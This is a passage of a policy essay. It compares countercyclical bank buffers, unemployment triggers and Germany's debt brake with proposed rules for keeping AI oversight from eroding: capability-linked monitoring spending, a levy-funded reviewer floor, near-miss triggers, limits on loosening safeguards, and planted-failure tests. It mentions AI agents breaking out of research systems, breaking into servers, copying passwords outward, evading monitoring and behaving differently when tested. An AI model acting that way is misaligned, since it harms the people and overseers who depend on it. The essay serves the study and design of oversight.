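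2. If warning signs appear, they raise it further.
3. When financial stress threatens lending, they release some or all of it.
4. They leave it low until a shortage of capital no longer holds back lending.

The main argument for a neutral rate is that a crisis can arrive without a credit boom, as the pandemic did. Miettinen and Nier also found that losses in past banking crises were large even when credit had not grown strongly beforehand. A neutral rate is also politically easier, because officials don't have to prove that a boom is under way before banks hold any buffer.

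The cost of the buffer appears modest. Studies cited in the IMF paper put the long-run loss from one more percentage point of capital at no more than 0.02 to 0.35 percent of GDP. In Switzerland, a one-point increase in the buffer raised mortgage rates by 0.08 percentage points, or about $320 a year on a $400,000 loan. An increase that small is unlikely to stop a housing boom, but the Basel Committee always regarded restraining booms as a side benefit.

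The buffer may also add less protection than the official rate implies. *The impact of capital requirements on bank capital* (Albertazzi, Ponte Marques and colleagues, 2025) found that banks offset about half of an increase in other capital requirements by cutting the capital they held voluntarily. If banks reacted similarly to a 2 percent buffer, it would add only about half that much to their actual capital. The regulator would still gain something, because banks could not pay out the required part to shareholders before a crisis.

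Many central banks have set their neutral rates low. Central Banking's *Neutral counter-cyclical capital buffer averages less than 1%* reports an average of 0.6 percent and a median of 0.3 percent among 22 central banks in 2025. Bulgaria has been stricter. BTA's *Bulgaria's Central Bank Keeps Countercyclical Capital Buffer Rate for Banks at 2%* reports that it kept that rate for the last quarter of 2026 although credit was lower than usual relative to GDP. Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas' *Circular No. 1235* (2026) combines a positive neutral buffer with a phased cut in the fixed minimum for banks' core capital. A country can therefore make part of its existing capital requirement releasable instead of adding a new requirement.

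Some economists think varying the buffer is a mistake. *A Static Capital Buffer is Hard To Beat* (Canzoneri, Diba and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which capital requirements discourage wasteful risks but also reduce useful bank deposits. The best requirement may rise or fall in a boom, depending on what caused the boom, and officials cannot know all the causes. In the model, simple rules in line with the Basel guidance perform poorly, and a small constant buffer can do much better. By contrast, *A quantitative analysis of the countercyclical capital buffer* (Faria e Castro) uses a different model, in which a countercyclical buffer makes financial crises less likely and the resulting recessions milder.

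Hecker, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust design of countercyclical capital buffer rules*, tested the same type of rule in 12 models of the economy to find a version that would work whichever model was right. In some models it was best not to vary the buffer at all, while in others it was best to vary it aggressively. The rules that performed well across all 12 varied the buffer only slightly.

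A column in American Banker argues for abolishing the US buffer on more practical grounds. The Fed has never used it, and it applies mainly to banks with more than $250 billion in assets, so it would not have covered Silicon Valley Bank. Investors would also take an increase as a sign that the Fed saw unusual danger, which could cause the panic the buffer is meant to prevent. The column suggests raising the minimum stress-test buffer instead.

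The concern about panic is reasonable for a buffer that regulators raise only when they see danger. It is weaker for a positive neutral buffer, which is set above zero even in ordinary times and so is no cause for alarm. Abolishing the buffer would also leave regulators with less capital to release. In 2020, some authorities without a releasable buffer instead relaxed accounting standards for banks' bad loans, which can hide losses.

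Miettinen and Nier suggest that countries without the data or staff to adjust a buffer often should keep it at a constant rate in normal times and cut it to zero in periods of serious stress. This is much like the constant buffer that Canzoneri and colleagues favour, except that regulators can release it. The approach has not yet been through a long calm, and regulators could still decide after ten quiet years that the normal rate was too high.

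### Unemployment insurance and the Sahm trigger

Unemployment insurance adjusts to booms and slumps without an official having to recognise them. In most US states, workers who lose their jobs can receive part of their former wages for up to 26 weeks. If a million more people claim $400 a week, the government pays out another $400 million a week without a vote, and the payments stop when those people find work.

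Taxes have a similar effect, because people pay less when they earn less. Masur and Posner, in *Should Regulation Be Countercyclical?*, report that US automatic stabilisers were worth $386 billion in fiscal year 2012, then fell to $277 billion in 2013 and $192 billion in 2014 as the economy recovered. The three-year total was about the size of the 2009 stimulus package, which Congress had to debate and pass. They cite an estimate that stabilisers offset 34 percent of the income that newly unemployed workers lost in the United States, and 47 percent in the European Union. Nearly all economists accept that automatic stabilisers are useful, though they disagree about stimulus in general.

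Ordinary stabilisers may be too small for a severe recession, so some economists want additional help to start automatically. In 2019 Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, proposed sending payments to households whenever unemployment rose quickly. Payments would start when the average unemployment rate over the latest three months was at least 0.5 percentage points above the lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months, because a rise that large probably means a recession has begun. In past data, this threshold was reached within a few months of the start of every US recession since 1970.

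The Sahm rule gave what looks like a false alarm in 2024. The three-month average unemployment rate reached 4.13 percent in July, 0.53 points above its recent low of 3.6 percent, but the economy kept growing for the rest of the year. Unemployment had risen partly because immigration and other changes had brought more people into the workforce, and Sahm warned at the time that the signal might be misleading. Congress had not adopted her proposal to tie stimulus payments to the rule, so no payments went out. If it had, the government would have stimulated an economy that did not need it. A threshold of 0.8 points would have avoided the mistake but would also have delayed help in real recessions.

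### Extended benefits and a badly set trigger

The United States already has a trigger of this kind for longer unemployment benefits. Since 1970, the extended benefits programme has offered workers in states with high unemployment up to 13 more weeks, and sometimes 20, after their regular benefits run out. Masur and Posner mention it as a rule that takes effect automatically when unemployment reaches 5 percent or other criteria are met. But the trigger has often failed to keep benefits available when workers needed them.

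One reason is that the standard 5 percent threshold applies to the insured unemployment rate, which is roughly the share of insured workers receiving regular benefits. If 8 percent of a state's workers are unemployed but only 40 percent of the unemployed receive regular benefits, the insured rate is about 3.2 percent and the programme stays off. People who have used up their regular benefits also drop out of the count, so a long slump can lower the measured rate while the people the programme is supposed to help are still out of work.

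The standard trigger also requires the insured rate to be at least 20 percent higher than its average in the same weeks of the previous two years. Suppose it jumps from 3 to 5.5 percent and stays there:

| Year at 5.5 percent | Average of the previous two years | Current rate relative to that average | Extended benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3% | 83% higher | On |
| Second | 4.25% | 29% higher | On |
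| Third | 5.5% | The same | Off |

The benefits end in the third year although unemployment has not improved. As with the credit gap, the benchmark has absorbed the bad years.

States can add a trigger based on total unemployment, but many have not done so permanently, partly because they normally pay half the cost of extended benefits. Congress has also made the programme harder to activate. In 1981, as a recession was beginning, it raised the standard threshold from 4 to 5 percent. In later recessions it has relied on temporary programmes, each of which needed a new law and had an end date. After the 2008 crisis it temporarily let states compare current unemployment with the rate three years earlier instead of two.

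### Germany's debt brake

A government can usually undo the limits it sets on itself. Germany added a "debt brake" to its constitution in 2009. It limited the federal government's structural deficit, which excludes the effects of the business cycle, to 0.35 percent of GDP. The government could borrow more in a recession. If output was 3 percent below normal, for example, the formula allowed roughly another 0.6 percent of GDP.

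A majority of the members of parliament could suspend the limit in an emergency, and they did so for 2020, 2021 and 2022. The pandemic was the kind of emergency the clause was for. But the government then tried to move €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. In November 2023 the constitutional court ruled this illegal, and parliament responded by suspending the limit for 2023 as well, when the year was almost over.

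In March 2025, Germany's parliament amended the constitution to exempt most defence spending above 1 percent of GDP from the borrowing limit. The amendment also allowed €500 billion of borrowing outside the limit for infrastructure and climate projects. The outgoing parliament passed it after an election because supporters were less sure of a two-thirds majority in the new parliament.

Germany's debt brake did have some effect. Public debt fell from about 80 percent of GDP in 2010 to about 60 percent in 2019, though economic growth and low interest rates also helped. The court's ruling shows that the rule constrained the government, and the amendment needed support from more than one party. Critics blame the brake for years of low public investment. If they are right, loosening it may have been an improvement. Either way, putting the rule in the constitution made it harder to change, but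 not permanent.

### Masur and Posner's doubts

Masur and Posner ask whether governments should vary regulation in general with the economy, tightening it in booms and relaxing it in recessions. Their concern is jobs rather than safety. Complying with regulations costs companies money, so suspending some rules in a recession might stimulate the economy as a tax cut would. The only deliberately countercyclical regulation they found was on bank capital, and they give several reasons to doubt that the approach would work well elsewhere.

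The most important objection to loosening regulations in recessions and tightening them in booms is that a good regulation is worth having every year. Suppose a rule against water pollution saves lives worth $100 million a year. If an agency suspends it for a one-year recession, people die whom the rule would have saved, and a stricter rule in the next boom can't undo those deaths. If the original rule struck the right balance, tightening it would also cost more than it was worth.

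Suspending a rule may also provide little stimulus. A factory that has already bought equipment to clean its smoke saves only the running costs, and may lay off the people who operate it. Its owners may keep the money instead of spending it. Tax cuts and benefits can reach people who are more likely to spend, without adding pollution.

Countercyclical regulation also has practical problems. A US agency usually needs months to formally change a regulation, and the recession may be over by then. It can stop enforcing a rule overnight, but it can resume just as quickly, so companies may not rely on the change. An automatic trigger would be faster, if the agency had already written it into the rule. Masur and Posner conclude that countercyclical regulation makes sense only when other kinds of stimulus do not work or politicians will not use them.

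Their argument suggests that a countercyclical rule makes sense only when the benefit or cost of the protection changes over the cycle. Bank capital meets this condition because banks can build it cheaply from their profits in good years and need it most in a crisis. The pollution rule mostly does not, because dirty water is as harmful in a boom as in a slump. When neither the benefit nor the cost changes much, a constant standard is better, and the only task is to stop people from lowering it.

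### What makes such a rule work

The **default** matters a great deal, because officials often do nothing:

| Rule | What happens if officials do nothing |
|---|---|
| Standard Basel buffer | Stays at zero, even in a boom |
| Positive neutral buffer | Stays at the neutral rate |
| Dynamic provisioning | Reserve grows in good years and shrinks in bad ones |
| Unemployment insurance | Payments rise and fall with claims |
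| Extended benefits | Start and stop at the trigger, even if it is badly set |
| Debt brake | Limit stays in force, with more room to borrow in recessions |

The indicator should measure how much could go wrong, not how well things have gone lately. It also needs testing against a long boom and a long slump, because both the credit gap and the extended benefits trigger failed once bad years had become part of the benchmark. No single indicator is reliable enough to follow blindly, so a second one that fails for different reasons helps.

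How early a protection must be triggered depends on how long it takes to build. Unemployment benefits can start within weeks of a layoff, but banks may get a year's notice of a higher buffer and then need profits to fill it. A warning six months before a crisis is therefore too late for the buffer, which is another reason to hold some protection all the time.

Regulators should release a buffer only when they have evidence that its protection is needed, and a calm period is not such evidence. Miettinen and Nier argue that regulators should not cut a buffer below its neutral rate just because risk indicators have improved. Banks would gain little from a cut when they have capital to spare, and rebuilding the buffer would take time. When regulators release it, they should say how long the release will last.

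Someone must be able to override the rule, because no formula can anticipate every case. Germany's emergency clause let the government respond to the pandemic without abandoning the debt brake, and the constitutional court later stopped it from using the clause for other spending. An override is safer if it expires on a fixed date and can be reviewed by someone who doesn't benefit from it.

Economists also disagree about how much to leave to officials' judgement. Money and Banking's *Time-varying Capital Requirements* argues that a buffer that officials adjust at their discretion is unlikely to work in practice. The Cleveland Fed's *Are the New Basel III Capital Buffers Countercyclical?* (2018) suggests a buffer that falls automatically in recessions. Officials released buffers promptly in 2020 without such a rule, but they had much more trouble raising them in the good years before. Automatic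 rules would therefore be most useful for raising buffers.

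## What rules could keep AI safety margins from shrinking, and how might they fail?

In 2020, countercyclical buffers could help only in countries whose regulators had already raised them. Rules for AI would similarly need to raise protection during quiet periods, when few people feel any urgency, or at least stop it from falling.

Five rules could help keep AI safety margins from shrinking. AI companies and researchers have published proposals similar to parts of these rules, but the levy, the near-miss count, the time limits and nearly all the numbers below are hypothetical.

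| Rule | Indicator | Action | Who can override it | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-linked safeguards | Ability of a company's best models | The required spending on oversight rises | A regulator, publicly and for at most 90 days | OpenAI's compulsory monitoring above a set level of ability |
| Oversight floor | Share of risky activity that gets checked | A levy pays for enough reviewers | The legislature | Illinois makes large developers pay the costs of running its AI law |
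| Near-miss trigger | Near misses in a quarter | The riskiest work stops until someone finds the cause | An independent investigator | OpenAI's automatic stop when a research model reaches the internet |
| Brake on loosening | A proposal to weaken a safeguard | The old safeguard stays until outsiders have reviewed the evidence | The company, in an emergency, for at most 30 days | Utah's staged easing of physician review |
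| Planted failures | Share of planted failures that reviewers catch | Work slows until the share recovers | A testing team independent of the reviewers' managers | Fake weapons in airport X-ray images |

### Safeguards that rise with capability

A ban on weakening safeguards cannot stop passive erosion, in which models become more capable while safeguards stay the same. The direct remedy is to raise protection whenever models become more capable, regardless of how many incidents there have been. OpenAI has used a simple version of this since August, basing its monitoring rules on how capable a model is.

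Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes pretraining loss as a common measure that could support such a rule across the industry. This loss, often expressed as perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and a lower loss usually means a more capable model. Companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model.

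A requirement could also rise gradually. As an illustration, suppose the law makes each developer spend 5 percent of its computing power on oversight, and adds 3 percentage points every time capability doubles, up to a cap of 20 percent:

required share = 5% + 3 points × number of doublings (at most 20%).

One possible measure of capability is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put its doubling time at 3.6 months. A year therefore brings 12/3.6, or about 3.3, doublings, and the requirement rises to 15 percent:

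| Months without an incident | Doublings | Capability-linked rule | Rule driven only by incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 6 | 1.7 | 10% | 5% |
| 12 | 3.3 | 15% | 5% |
| 18 | 5 | 20% | 5% |
| 24 | 6.7 | 20% (cap) | 5% |

Only the doubling time comes from data. Nobody has measured how much extra oversight each doubling requires, so 3 points could be far too much or far too little. The total is not absurd, because OpenAI's new monitoring already adds about 20 percent to the cost of the activity it covers.

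A gradual formula gives companies less reason to dispute a measurement than Anthropic's old thresholds did. A company that understated its model's time horizon by 10 percent would save only about 0.5 points of computing power under the formula, but could avoid a halt under an all-or-nothing threshold.

The cap allows passive erosion to resume after 18 months. One solution is to combine the formula with a limit like Pachocki's. A company that reached the cap could not train a more capable model until it showed that its oversight was still adequate.

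Somebody also needs the power to override the formula, for example if a faulty test doubles the requirement overnight. OpenAI's leaders can overrule their safety advisers, but they are also responsible for the product. An outside regulator would have less to gain from an exemption.

### Finding something to measure

Bank regulators agree on how to calculate the ratio of credit to GDP, even though it has a poor record as a guide, but AI has no agreed equivalent. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure works like a thermometer, on which each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. The formula above assumes that every doubling matters equally, but Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that progress from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five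 hours. Both are tenfold increases, so the formula would add 10 points for each. However, the distortion is mostly between 2 and 30 minutes, and the best public models are now far beyond that range.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single measurement. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. A change of that size would leave the requirement after a year between 14 and 16 percent. But a systematic error in those human times could change a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would shift the requirement by 3.6 points under the formula. A regulator should therefore follow the trend over several models instead of the latest result.

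Tests may also exaggerate what models can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal use. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the formula, which counts doublings from a starting point, could raise costs faster than useful ability rises. A constant gap would not affect it. Success at ordinary work is also an imperfect guide to danger, since an agent that fails at a long project might still break into a server.

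A company can also game any measure that costs it money. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed Pachocki's proposal but found three drawbacks in pretraining loss as a basis for limits. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the details:

- **It misses later training.** OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
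- **It is easy to game.** A company could change how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse, without making the model weaker, at almost no cost.
- **It could shift work into riskier training.** Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of training environments contributed to recent incidents.

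Kaplan suggests also tracking a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. With four measures, gaming one would help a company less, but the regulator would have to decide how to combine them. Suppose each measure has an independent 10 percent chance of giving a reading that is much too high. If the regulator goes by the highest reading, the chance of a false alarm is 34 percent. If it goes by the second highest, the chance is 5 percent, but it will miss a danger that only one measure detects. Using the second highest seems reasonable for a general spending requirement, but a high reading on ability to evade monitoring should be enough on its own to tighten the rules.

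The regulator also has to count unreleased models. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's charts include three models from August, September and November that the public cannot use. The November model scored well above the best one on sale. METR's 3.6-month trend describes public models, so a requirement based on it could lag behind the models a company already runs internally.

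The measurement problem is a strong objection to a precise formula, but the basic rule doesn't need exact measurements. A regulator can tell that last year's monitoring needs another look without knowing whether capability rose eightfold or twelvefold in a year.

### A floor under oversight, paid for by a levy

A company that must spend 15 percent of its computing power on oversight could still cut the people who read the alerts. Legal minimums for review and staffing would prevent this. For example, the law could require reviewers to check at least 95 percent of high-risk alerts within a day, and require each developer to employ at least 20 people with the authority to stop a run.

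A levy could pay for a second group of reviewers outside the companies. At 0.5 percent of revenue, a developer with $10 billion in sales would pay $50 million a year, enough for 200 reviewers at $250,000 each. Barkett and colleagues want outside evaluators to have funding from sources other than the organisations they evaluate. A levy would not fully satisfy them, because the money would still come from the industry. But if a public body collected the levy and assigned the reviewers, no company could threaten to switch to a more agreeable evaluator.

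A levy on computing power would have very different effects from a levy on revenue. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. These included models that advanced the frontier. A levy on training runs above the 10^26 threshold in the 2023 US executive order would have missed them. A charge on all the chips a company uses would be harder to escape, but it would not rise when the company learned to do more with the same chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes someone at METR as saying that such efficiency gains account for much of the recent acceleration.

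Revenue is a better base because it tends to grow with use, as does the number of sessions that need checking. But a company that kept its best model for internal research would pay too little, so the levy needs a minimum charge for any developer of frontier models. Revenue also falls in a slump, when the company is most tempted to cut its own safety staff. If sales dropped from $10 billion to $4 billion, the levy would fall from $50 million to $20 million. Charging it on average sales over three years would smooth the drop, much as Spain's banks smoothed their losses, and the levy would fall only to $40 million in the first year.

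The most serious objection to a staffing floor is that it could preserve jobs that software does better. A company might meet the floor by hiring 200 people to approve alerts they barely read. The rule should therefore mainly set a minimum for the work done, rather than for the number of staff. If a company can show that software catches as many problems as its reviewers, it should be allowed to replace most of the reviewers.

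AI should not be able to replace all the people who do safety work. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If monitoring models share a weakness with the models they monitor, both could fail at once, and people might be the only independent check. EleutherAI, a research group, has built a mathematical model of whether oversight can keep up as AI does more of the work of building AI. In its central case, about a quarter of AI work ends up undermining oversight. Keeping that share just under 10 percent would take detection and repair three to six times as effective as the mathematical model assumes. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that today's spending would be a poor permanent minimum.

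Changing the floor would take a vote of the legislature, so the floor would be slower to update than a regulator's rule, but harder for a company to lower quietly in a year without serious incidents.

### Tightening after near misses

A cluster of near misses can reveal danger even when no serious incident has been publicly reported. A rule could require a company to pause its riskiest research after three or more near misses in a quarter, until an independent investigator has found the cause. OpenAI's automatic stop for models that reach the internet is similar, but a single event triggers it.

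The trigger number has to allow for chance. If a company averages one near miss a quarter, it will have three or more in about 8 percent of quarters, or roughly once every three years, even if nothing has changed. If its true rate triples, a trigger set at three has a 58 percent chance of going off in the first quarter and an 82 percent chance of doing so within two. A higher number would cause fewer false alarms but take longer to detect a real change.

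If a company's agents do twice as much work and cause near misses at the same rate per task, the expected number of near misses doubles and the chance of a shutdown rises from 8 to 32 percent. The trigger should still use the total, because the public faces twice as much danger, although the company might call this unfair since its agents are no worse than before. The rate per task is useful to investigators, who need to know whether the agents' behaviour has changed.

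The trigger also gives companies a strong reason to hide near misses. Suppose a shutdown costs $100 million and a concealed near miss has a one-in-five chance of being discovered. Concealment then saves money on average unless discovery costs more than $500 million, which would require a fine of more than $400 million on top of the shutdown. The highest fine under the three state laws is $3 million. Even without deliberate concealment, staff may classify doubtful cases as minor or stop looking for them.

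Aviation separates safety reports from punishment. Barkett and colleagues propose a similar system for AI, in which reports are anonymous and aren't used to assign blame. A rule that shuts down research whenever someone honestly reports a problem would undermine that system.

The best compromise is to count only events that a company would find hard to conceal, such as those that affect an outside organisation. Hugging Face, for example, announced its break-in three days before OpenAI's own alarm went off. Lehane (2026) says in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wants the law to require prompt written notice when a model breaks into another organisation's protected systems. Those notices could go to the regulator too. Confidential reports of lesser events would go to a separate body, which could publish general lessons but not stop anyone's research.

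An unusually long period without reported near misses could also prompt an inspection. If similar companies average one near miss a quarter, a company with the same risk has only a 1.8 percent chance of going a year without any. That is a good reason to inspect, but it doesn't prove concealment, because the company may simply be safer.

Better detection can also raise the count. EleutherAI examined Anthropic's published test results and found signs that newer audits reveal more misbehaviour in the same model. It recommends running new audits on old models. Suppose last year's audit found two serious problems in last year's model, and this year's audit finds five in the new one. If the new audit also finds four in the old model, most of the apparent increase comes from better auditing. Without that check, the trigger would penalise a company for improving its audits.

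A rise in observed misbehaviour should trigger tighter safeguards, but a low count should never be a reason to relax them. In EleutherAI's simulations, observed misbehaviour usually rises before oversight fails, but every path that ends well has a counterpart that looks almost the same and ends badly.

### A brake on loosening

Companies have changed important safety promises without waiting for outsiders to judge the evidence. Illinois will make large developers explain such changes, but it won't require them to win an argument first. A stronger rule would keep the old safeguard in place until the company had taken three steps:

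1. It publishes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk will stay acceptable.
2. It waits 60 days while other people respond.
3. Outside reviewers examine the evidence, including what the company cannot publish, and agree that it supports the change.

The company would then ease the safeguard in stages and state in advance what would make it reverse course, as Utah's prescribing pilot does.

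OpenAI's plan for safety documentation during frontier training has a similar aim. Barkett and colleagues want each stage of a model's release to depend on positive evidence of safety, and they want people who are not responsible for shipping the model to have the power to halt it. Both proposals are about developing or releasing models, so applying the same standard to removing a safeguard extends their ideas.

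A record without serious incidents while the safeguard was in place should not be enough for a safety case. The company should also show what happens without the safeguard, for example by removing it from a small, closely monitored share of low-risk work. The case must also cover expected progress in AI capabilities. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 46 percent during a 60-day wait, so evidence about the model the company had on the first day could be out of date by the last.

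Safety cases could become paperwork. A company with a large staff could produce 300 pages that nobody outside can properly check. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a distant goal and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Ziosi and colleagues list how much risk to accept among the field's open problems. Barkett and colleagues say that organisations can complete every safety process and still drift, so new procedures are unlikely to be enough on their own.

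These are good reasons not to rely on safety cases to approve dangerous new activities. They matter less when a company wants to weaken a safeguard, because the burden of proof is on the company. If reviewers find the argument unconvincing or too hard to assess, the safeguard stays in place, so a poor safety case costs the company money but does not expose the public to more risk.

That protection depends on what reviewers can see and say. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic let it share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could still disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. That concern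 is legitimate, but the removals leave the public to trust METR's judgement. When a developer is deciding whether to loosen a safeguard, a second team of reviewers should see the same confidential evidence and reach its own conclusion.

There may also be too few reviewers. In September, OpenAI supported two California bills that could help, according to Lehane. SB 813 would set up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet independence standards.

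A rule that makes safeguards hard to drop may also lead companies to adopt fewer of them. Managers might tell an engineer who wants to try an experimental monitor that the company could be stuck with it for years. The rule should therefore exempt trials with a published end date. OpenAI's two-week training pause in August would have qualified, but its promise to monitor all training with tools would not.

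Emergencies need an exception too. If a monitoring system starts leaking users' private data, the company should switch it off at once, tell the regulator within a day, and either repair it or begin the full procedure within 30 days.

### Planted failures

When nothing goes wrong, reviewers get little practice and managers cannot tell whether the reviewers are any good. Planted failures help with both problems. A testing team adds records to the ordinary queue that show an AI agent misbehaving, for example by copying a password to an outside address, and counts how many the reviewers catch.

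Suppose one alert in 10,000 is real and a reviewer checks 50 a day. The reviewer will see a real one about once every 200 working days. If the testing team plants one in every 50 alerts, the reviewer spends 2 percent of their time on planted alerts but sees one every day. Planted targets had this benefit in the student search experiments.

Planted failures also directly measure how well monitoring works, while two years without a serious incident provide almost no evidence of it. If reviewers catch 54 of 60 planted failures, their true success rate on failures of that kind is probably between 80 and 95 percent. If they catch 540 of 600, it is probably between 87 and 92 percent. A company can collect 600 results in a few months. If the success rate fell below a set level, such as 85 percent, the company would have to cut back on risky work until reviewers improved.

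OpenAI is developing automated tests that continually attack the barriers around its research systems. These are the closest published precedent among AI companies, but they test the barriers more than the staff. A similar exercise could test whether staff meet the company's 30-minute deadline for the most serious alerts, and might have revealed a delay like the one in September before it happened.

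Reviewers may learn to recognise planted failures, or they may improve mainly at finding real failures that resemble the planted ones, as the students did. The testing team can reduce these problems by using records of near misses, asking outsiders to write new cases and changing the mix often. It should also ask the newest models to design attacks. If monitors catch 90 percent of last year's attacks but only 60 percent of the new ones, the company has found passive erosion without having to measure general capability.

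AI models sometimes notice that they are being tested, which can make their behaviour misleading. This matters more when the test uses a live agent than when reviewers examine a finished record, because no model is acting during the review.

Too many false emergencies would make real ones less credible. If nine in ten urgent alerts are drills, staff may assume the tenth is too and delay their response. Planted failures should therefore be common in routine queues and rare among urgent alerts. Staff should not learn that an alert was planted until they have responded.

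### Pushing work to laxer companies and countries

A developer that follows strict rules could fall behind one that does not. In the earlier illustration, raising oversight from 5 to 15 percent of computing power leaves 85 percent for other work instead of 95. If progress depended only on that remainder, the developer would need about 13.4 months to make the progress it used to make in 12. It would fall about six weeks further behind an unregulated rival each year.

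Six weeks a year could be decisive in a close race, so these rules work best if all the leading developers follow them. A law can achieve this within one country. Lehane writes that OpenAI wants mandatory national rules for the few frontier laboratories, and increasingly believes that compatible international standards will be necessary. OpenAI's support is partly self-interested, since such rules would also bind its competitors, but that does not make the argument wrong.

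When a bank lends abroad, its home regulator can discourage evasion by applying the capital buffer set by the borrower's country. Similarly, each country could apply its AI rules to every frontier model sold there, wherever it was trained, so that developers would gain less by moving abroad. This would not cover models that a foreign company used only internally or models that anyone could download. Lehane expects open models around the world to approach today's frontier, but he does not want frontier rules to become a way of regulating open models, so OpenAI's proposal would not fully close this gap.

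Some of the five rules are more exposed to this problem than others. Planted failures take a little staff time, and a brake on loosening costs nothing until a company wants to remove a safeguard. Spending requirements and shutdowns cost much more, so they depend more on what rivals do.

### Where the comparison with bank buffers fails

Banks are supposed to run down their buffers in a crisis, but a crisis is when people most need AI safeguards. If agents have just broken out of a company's research systems, the company should not turn off its monitors.

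An AI company could still release spare capacity. Of a 15 percent requirement, for example, 12 points might go to continuous monitoring and 3 to a reserve of computing power and trained staff. In quiet periods, the reserve staff would plant failures and audit old models. After an incident, they would investigate the cause while the monitoring continued. They could start immediately, whereas a company that began hiring after the incident might wait months.

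Masur and Posner's condition, that countercyclical rules make sense only when the cost or benefit of protection changes over the cycle, also limits the comparison. The need for AI protection depends mainly on what models can do and how widely people use them. Most AI safeguards should therefore tighten as capability and use grow, regardless of how recently an incident occurred, rather than be countercyclical in the strict sense. Such a rule seems countercyclical only because people would otherwise let protection lag when nothing was going wrong.

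### When tightening becomes waste

Rules that tighten easily but rarely loosen will accumulate mistakes. Suppose a company adds one safeguard a year, each using 2 percent of its computing power, and half of them turn out to be useless. After ten years, it is wasting 10 percent of its computing power. Its engineers will know this and may start to treat the useful safeguards with contempt too. Opponents of the rules will also have a good argument for abolishing the whole system.

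Planted failures can help identify wasteful safeguards. If an expensive monitor goes through 1,000 varied tests without catching anything that a cheaper one misses, that is much better evidence for removing it than two years without a serious incident. Rules that slow the loosening of safeguards must then let the company remove it. If reviewers never approve a change, the rules amount to a ban, and companies will put their effort into lobbying against them. The regulator should publish how many requests reviewers approve and how long they take.

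The spending formula needs correction too. A regulator could review its numbers every two years and raise or lower them based on evidence of how well oversight works. If the evidence is inconclusive, the numbers should stay the same. Otherwise a long calm could persuade officials to lower them, just as it led banks and their regulators to relax.

### Which rules survive

Testing with planted failures is the most robust option. It is cheap and measures protection directly, and a company could start without a law or the cooperation of other companies or countries. It works only if the testing team is independent, the cases keep getting harder and a poor result has consequences.

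The rule limiting when safeguards can be loosened is also still worth using, provided that it exempts temporary trials and reviewers can see the confidential evidence. It cannot stop margins from shrinking passively, without anyone loosening a safeguard, so it needs to be paired with safeguards that increase with AI capability. Those are still worth using too, but in a rougher form than the formula above, with several measures, broad increases and coverage of unreleased models. They also need most leading developers to take part, and any exact percentages would be guesswork for now.

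A minimum level of oversight is worth requiring if it guarantees that people check the work and can stop it. A rule that only set a minimum number of employees would soon be out of date. A levy on average revenue is a sensible way to fund outside reviewers, but governments could also fund them from general taxation if the legislature protected the budget.

The near-miss trigger is the weakest of the five. It is worth keeping only for events that outsiders can verify, and even then a regulator should expect a false alarm every few years. For other near misses, companies and regulators would learn more from confidential reports that do not automatically stop anyone's work.
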